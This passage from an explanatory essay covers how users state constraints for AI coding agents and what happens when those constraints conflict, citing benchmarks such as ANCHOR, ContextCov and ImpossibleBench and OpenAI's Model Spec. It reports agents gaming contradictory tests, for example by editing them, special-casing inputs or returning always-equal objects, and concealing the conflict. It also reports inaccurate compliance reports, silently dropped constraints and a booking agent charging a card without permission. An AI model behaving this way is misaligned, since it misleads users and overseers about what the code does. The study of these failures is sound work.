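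For the TODO app, "buy milk" is a better test value than "x", because an app might sensibly refuse one-letter tasks. The test should also look for the new task anywhere in the list, unless the user asked for new tasks to appear at the bottom. If the list must handle very long tasks or emoji, the user should say so in the request and test those cases separately.

An AI can help to find these gaps before it writes any code. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), AI agents rebuilt ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. One agent turned the manual into a checklist of features and wrote tests for each. Another then listed every point that the manual omitted or left ambiguous and suggested an answer, and a person made the decision. The study doesn't measure how much this step helped. Ideally, the gaps would be found before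 the tests are written, since a test written first may already contain a guess about what the manual leaves unclear.

Replacing the fixed test with a judge model would avoid some overly strict values, but it creates other problems. Farinha's second benchmark, DualGauge, uses a judge to score its test results. In two tasks, the code never ran properly, and the judge passed every security test after only reading the code. The judge justified two other verdicts by citing a comment in the code that named a security requirement. A comment is a claim by whoever wrote the code, so a judge should see what happened when the program ran and treat comments with suspicion.

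### Turning written rules into checks

People who use coding agents regularly don't want to repeat the same constraints in every request. They often put them in an instruction file in the repository, commonly named AGENTS.md, which the agent reads before it starts. More than 60,000 public repositories have such a file, according to the website for the format. But the file is only text, and an agent can ignore it. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool of the same name that turns the rules into checks:

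1. The tool splits the file into separate rules and keeps track of the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to tests of the backend.
2. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Another step sorts the rules by how a check could enforce them.
4. An AI coding agent writes a small program for each rule that a program can check, and instructions for a judge model for each of the rest.
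5. The checks run while the agent works. When one fails, the agent sees which rule it broke and can correct the mistake.

The kind of check depends on the rule. Sharma gives these examples from the instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor.

| Rule | How the tool checks it | If the agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the command "npm run compile" | A wrapper inspects each command before it runs | The wrapper blocks the command |
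| No unnecessary brackets in arrow functions | A search through the grammatical structure of the code | The agent gets the line number and a suggested correction |
| Only certain folders may hold code for the main window | A map of the files and their connections | The agent learns which file is in the wrong place |
| No component may use another's storage keys just to change that component | A judge model reads the change | The tool gives a warning |

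The rule about "npm run compile" is a means constraint, so it has to be checked during the work. The wrapper replaces the real "npm" program, checks each command, and passes it on if it breaks no rule. An agent could probably get around the wrapper by calling the real program by its full path. The tool is meant to stop an agent that makes mistakes, not one that is trying to break the rules.

Sharma tested the tool on 300 bug reports from 12 repositories, with GPT-5.2 writing the repairs. In one group of runs, the agent's only help was the instruction file. In the other, it also got up to five rounds of feedback from the checks. The paper's results can be expressed as the three rates from SWE-Gate.

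| | Functional success | Constraint following | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 53.0% | 69.2% | 36.7% |
| Instruction file and checks | 57.3% | 90.7% | 52.0% |

Among all repairs, working or not, 88.3% broke no rule with the checks, compared with 67.0% with the file alone. Functional success rose slightly. This doesn't contradict the losses in SWE-Gate, where only one group of agents knew the constraint. Here both groups knew the rules, but the checks gave one group feedback and extra chances to correct mistakes.

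Some of the improvement in compliance is to be expected, because the same checks produced both the feedback and the scores. A check can also misrepresent a rule. The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the repositories' existing code, and human reviewers confirmed 82.8% of a sample of 384. Some of the agents' apparent compliance may therefore be with rules that the instruction file doesn't contain. The repositories had no instruction files, so a language model wrote them from existing documentation and settings.

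In a third group of runs, a critic model commented on each repair instead. Sharma reports that only 50.3% of these repairs broke no rules. But the paper gives the same count, percentage and average number of violations for the critic's own verdicts, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For "Use pnpm", it blocks three rival programs everywhere in the repository, although the developer may have wanted to block only one of them or to apply the rule in only one folder. This resembles the problem with "pass1", since the check enforces something nobody wrote down. Sharma prefers being too strict to missing a violation, and argues that strictness pushes developers to write clearer rules. Developers can also read and edit the checks before using them, which is worth doing because a check shows exactly how the tool has interpreted a rule.

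Of the 788 checks, 93 (12%) need a judge model because they depend on things that can't be determined from file names or syntax, such as what a piece of code is for or which part of the program a stored value belongs to. The judge may be wrong, so the tool only gives a warning and leaves the decision to a person.

"Code that a beginner can read" presumably belongs in this group, unless the user replaces it with a proxy such as "a comment above every function". "Don't copy code from the web" is only partly enforceable, because a wrapper could block commands that download files but couldn't detect code that the model reproduces from its training data.

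## What to do when the outcome and the constraints conflict

When an output doesn't meet every requirement, the user has to find out why before giving any of them up. Suppose the user of the TODO app adds two constraints: the app must never connect to a network, and a task added on the user's phone must appear at once on a partner's phone in another city. The AI delivers an app that works offline but keeps a separate list on each phone. Asking again more firmly won't help, because no app can meet both constraints. If the problem had instead been that the app lost its list whenever the browser closed, asking again might have been enough, because an app can be built to save its list.

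### Three kinds of conflict

- In a contradiction, no output can meet all the conditions. In symbols, no y has G(y) = 1 and C_i(y) = 1 for every i.
- In a failure by the AI, such an output exists, but this system doesn't produce it.
- With a costly constraint, the system can produce an acceptable output, but only one that does badly on the desiderata. An app that must run on a ten-year-old phone may have to do without the animations the user likes.

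One example that meets every condition, even a crude one, shows that the conditions don't contradict each other. A pencil sketch of a lighthouse with three boats and no lettering proves that a poster meeting those conditions is possible, so a generator that keeps adding letters is failing at a task that can be done. But an example may still exist even if neither the user nor the AI can think of one.

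Showing that conditions contradict each other takes an argument, usually a short one. For example, the partner's phone can't show a new task unless something sends the task there, and the first constraint rules that out. A user can ask the AI to explain the contradiction in two sentences and then check the explanation. If the AI says only that it tried several approaches and none worked, it hasn't shown a contradiction, and another model or another attempt may succeed. Some contradictions also depend on circumstances. There may be no flight under $400 that lands before noon today, but three tomorrow.

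If the request is long, the user can remove one condition at a time and see when the AI succeeds. Suppose it fails with all eight conditions but succeeds when either the word limit or the required list of ingredients is removed. The user can then examine those two conditions, although this test doesn't show whether they contradict each other or are just hard for this AI to combine.

To see how much a constraint worsens the outcome, the user can ask for one version with the constraint and one without, and compare them. The difference may be smaller than they feared. When a test fails, the user can also read the test, since the fault may lie there, as with the security test that required the password "pass1".

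### Strict priority and weighted scoring

When meeting a constraint would make the outcome worse, the user or the AI has to choose between outputs, commonly by one of two rules. Strict priority compares the outputs on the most important condition first and considers the next one only if they tie. Weighted scoring gives every condition a weight and adds up each output's weighted scores.

Suppose the constraint is that the app's code must not use outside libraries. Output A works and looks very good on a phone, but uses a library. Output B works without one but looks plain. Let the outcome and the desiderata each have weight 1, and the constraint weight w.

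| | Outcome | Constraint | Desiderata | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Output B | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 + w |

Weighted scoring selects A unless w exceeds 0.5. Strict priority selects B for any value of w, because the outputs tie on the outcome and B does better on the constraint.

The two rules are more similar than they look. Desiderata scores can't differ by more than 1, so better looks can never outweigh this constraint when w is above 1. But with w = 3, a blank page scores 3 because it uses no libraries, while A scores only 1.9. If the AI can't produce B, weighted scoring then ranks the blank page above a good app with one fault. That ranking is sometimes right, but the user should choose it deliberately, not get it as a side effect of setting a large weight.

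The main argument for strict priority is that an output that breaks a constraint is by definition unacceptable, however polished it is. Strict priority also needs no numbers. Weighted scoring picks A or B depending on whether the weight w is 0.45 or 0.55, and hardly anyone could say which of those their own weight is. With several constraints, weighted scoring can also favor an output that breaks a serious constraint with weight 1 over one that breaks three minor constraints with weight 0.4 each, because the minor weights add up to 1.2.

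The usual objection to strict priority is that it can sacrifice a great deal for something trivial. Under a limit of 120 words, a 121-word reply that answers the question ranks below a 120-word reply that leaves out the crucial step. The problem is worse when the AI can't be certain of meeting the constraint. Suppose one way of building the app has a 99.9% chance of meeting the constraint and scores 0.2 on the desiderata, while another has a 99.8% chance and scores 0.9. An AI that gives strict priority to meeting the constraint has to choose the first, though most users would prefer the second and check the result.

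A defender of strict priority could correctly answer that the word limit was never a constraint, since the user would happily accept 121 words. This doesn't help much in practice, because people write their conditions before they know what they will have to give up to meet them, and many realize only then that a condition was negotiable. Strict priority is therefore safest for the few conditions that the user would give up almost anything to keep, such as a legal requirement or a platform the app has to run on. The rest can go into the weighted sum. If meeting a strict condition turns out to require a very large sacrifice, the AI should report what would be lost and leave the decision to the user.

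When constraints contradict each other, no output meets all of them, so the AI has to prioritize. The user can state in the request which constraint matters more.

### Whether agents keep to a stated order

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents respect such an order. Its benchmark has 358 tasks from 23 code repositories, covering eight groups of programming languages. For each task, an automated process wrote constraints that a senior engineer might impose, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it or editing only certain folders. It based them on the repository's documentation and a known correct solution, then linked some of them, as the table shows.

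| Link | What the agent has to do | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Meet all the linked constraints | 58.1% |
| THEN | Meet them in the stated order | 46.7% |
| PRIORITY | Meet the more important one, even at the expense of the other | 64.0% |

A priority item might require a small code change and a thorough new test, with the test mattering more. The agents had 30 minutes per task. The repository's own tests checked whether the code worked, while simple programs and a judge model checked the code and the log of the agent's actions against the constraints.

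The best of the 19 combinations of model and agent software was Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline. It completed 43.6% of the tasks and met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but passed every item on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. At least 24.6% of the tasks therefore ended with working code that failed at least one item.

Agents did best on priority items, passing 64.0% of them, but an agent can pass without noticing the conflict because it only has to meet the more important constraint. The pass rate therefore doesn't show that agents are good at resolving conflicts. It is also not far above the average share of individual constraints that agents met in the 14 main combinations, which was about 58%. The failures are more informative, because in over a third of cases the agent didn't meet the constraint that the instructions had put first. According to Zhu and colleagues, agents in these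 cases tended to take the most direct route to working code and neglect the more important requirement.

The 19.0% is harder to interpret. An agent that rightly sacrifices the less important constraint passes the priority item but fails the item for the constraint it sacrificed, so it can't pass the whole checklist. Some tasks may also have been impossible. Five engineers judged 94% of the constraints in 50 tasks feasible. There are about eight constraints per task, so if the other 6% are spread evenly, about two tasks in five contain at least one constraint that is impossible or blocks the work. The share would be lower if those constraints were clustered in a few tasks.

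The judge model was also less reliable on items about order and priority. Its agreement with the engineers was 0.69 on those items and 0.86 on items that a simple rule could settle (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It sometimes accepted a trajectory in which the agent mentioned a constraint in its final report but had not acted on it.

A language model sorted the failures by apparent cause. It attributed 38.2% to the agent not noticing the constraint, 21.9% to the agent giving it too little importance, and only 5.2% to a lack of ability. These labels are guesses made after the fact, but if they are roughly right, many failures don't come from a hard trade-off, and making the top constraint more prominent might help as much as explaining its importance. The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5% of all checklist items in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, so a user who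 blames the model for a failure may only need a different program.

Adding the constraints raised the agents' task completion rate by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, with individual combinations ranging from a loss of 4.1 to a gain of 4.5. As Zhu and colleagues point out, an agent can also complete a task by ignoring the constraints, so these results don't rule out a conflict between the constraints and the tasks.

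### When the tests contradict the request

Coding agents often get two descriptions of the same outcome, one in words and one in the form of tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made the two disagree, to see which one models would serve. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, one with short self-contained problems and one with bugs from real repositories, and had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways:

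- It changed the expected answer in a single test. In one task, a function has to count certain whole numbers in a range. For one input the right answer is 2, and the altered test demands 3.
- It kept the correct test and added another that demands a different answer for the same input, so that the tests also contradict each other.

The agent's main instructions were to follow the written description, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to change the tests. An agent that passed the altered tests had therefore broken the instructions, which the researchers call cheating.

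GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on more than half of the repository tasks but very few of the short problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as detecting a test's input and returning the expected answer, or returning an object programmed to compare as equal to anything.

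The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. With the loosest version, which told the agent to follow the description and "pass all tests", GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85% of the tasks with contradictory tests. Those instructions were impossible to follow in full, but the rate stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the demand to pass all tests. With the strictest version, GPT-5 almost never cheated and o3 did so in about a third of tasks. Stricter wording helped much less on the repository tasks.

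Letting the agent submit a phrase that ended the run and flagged the task for a human worked better there. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the tasks with contradictory tests fell from over half to under a tenth, and o3's fell by about three quarters. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, whereas read-only access kept most of the benefit of having tests.

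These models gave more weight to the tests than to the written instructions, at least in larger projects. That habit is reasonable, since in most projects a failed test means that the code is wrong, and a test is often more precise than the description beside it. The fault is that the agent conceals the conflict, so a user who sees every test pass has no reason to suspect that the code does something they didn't ask for. The models in the study are all old now, so its rates are weak evidence about current ones, but telling the agent what to do about a faulty test is still a useful precaution that takes little effort.

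### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including when instructions conflict. The edition of October 2025 ranks instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's fixed rules rank highest, followed by its adjustable system rules, the developer of the product, the user, and finally default guidelines that anyone can override. Conflicts are then handled roughly as follows:

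1. If two instructions have different ranks, the model follows the higher one.
2. If they have the same rank, an instruction in a later message replaces an earlier one.
3. If the model can't fulfil an instruction, it should say so openly and attempt the rest. If there is no way to proceed, it should refuse.
4. If the user seems to have made a mistake, for instance by including contradictory information, the model should ask before doing anything costly.

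OpenAI ranks instructions in strict priority by who gave them, not by whether they state an outcome or a constraint. In one of its examples, a developer has set up a maths tutor that may only give hints, and a student asks for the full solution. The developer's constraint takes priority over the outcome the student wants.

The ranking doesn't help with the request for an offline app that shares its list, because both conditions come from the same user in the same message. Here OpenAI tells the model to consider the overall purpose of the exchange, much as Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to look for the user's final goals. Sharing probably matters more than staying offline if the app is for a couple who shop together, and less if it is for private medical notes.

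Under the second rule, a user can also remove a constraint by accident. A user who banned outside libraries in the first message and later asks for "the standard calendar library" has replaced the ban, perhaps without remembering it. A model that follows the rule correctly can still help by mentioning the earlier ban.

OpenAI is strictest about permissions. An agent has to stay within the scope the user agreed to, for example on spending and access to data, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the job within that scope, it has to ask for approval. Long and Chilton's booking agent, which charged the user's own card without permission, would have broken this rule.

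OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which, judging by its title, concerns the same problem as the third rule. The document is a target, and OpenAI acknowledges in the October edition that its models don't yet fully meet it. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 fell well short of saying openly that it couldn't fulfil an instruction. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests that measure how closely models follow the document.

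### Asking, refusing, delivering part or dropping a condition

An AI that can't meet every condition can ask the user what to give up, refuse the job, deliver what it can and report what is missing, or drop a condition without mentioning it.

When two conditions exclude each other and the request doesn't rank them, the AI should usually ask the user, if the user is there to answer. A guess may be wrong half the time, so a short question is worthwhile unless a wrong guess would be very easy to fix. The question should name the conflict and the choices, as in "Should the app stay offline, or should your partner see the same list?"

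Refusing makes sense when a partial result would be useless or harmful. A traveller who has to be in Washington by noon gains nothing from a ticket for a flight that lands at one, and may be unable to return it. The AI should still explain why it refused, because otherwise the user won't know whether to relax a condition or try a different model.

If the user is away, such as when an agent works overnight, delivering part of the job with a clear report is often better than either of these. This works especially well when the AI has failed at something, since the user may be able to supply what was missing. A useful report states the unmet condition at the top, describes what the AI did instead, and estimates what it would take to meet the condition. It can be as short as "The app works and stays offline. It does not share the list, which would need a network connection."

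The report has to be accurate, and agents aren't very good at this yet. In *ANCHOR*, constraints on reporting, such as listing the commands the agent had run, were the hardest of the ten categories, and agents met them only 41.0% of the time on average. The user should therefore check the most important conditions even if the report lists them as met.

Dropping a constraint without telling the user is the worst option, because the user may rely on it. Someone who believes their medical notes never leave the phone will write things in the app that they otherwise wouldn't. The harm depends little on how hard the condition was to meet, yet the models in Vasileva's experiments kept the easy conditions and dropped the hard ones.

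An AI can more defensibly stay silent about a missed desideratum than about a broken constraint. Few users want a paragraph about why the palette is slightly less muted than it could have been. But the AI often can't tell whether the user would accept a miss, and one line about it is quick to read.

The user can settle much of this in advance by adding a sentence to the request, such as "If you can't do all of this, keep the app offline, leave out the sharing, and tell me first what you left out." This ranks the two conditions, permits a partial result and asks for a report. Nobody has tested this exact sentence, but its last part resembles the strict wording and the way out that reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*.
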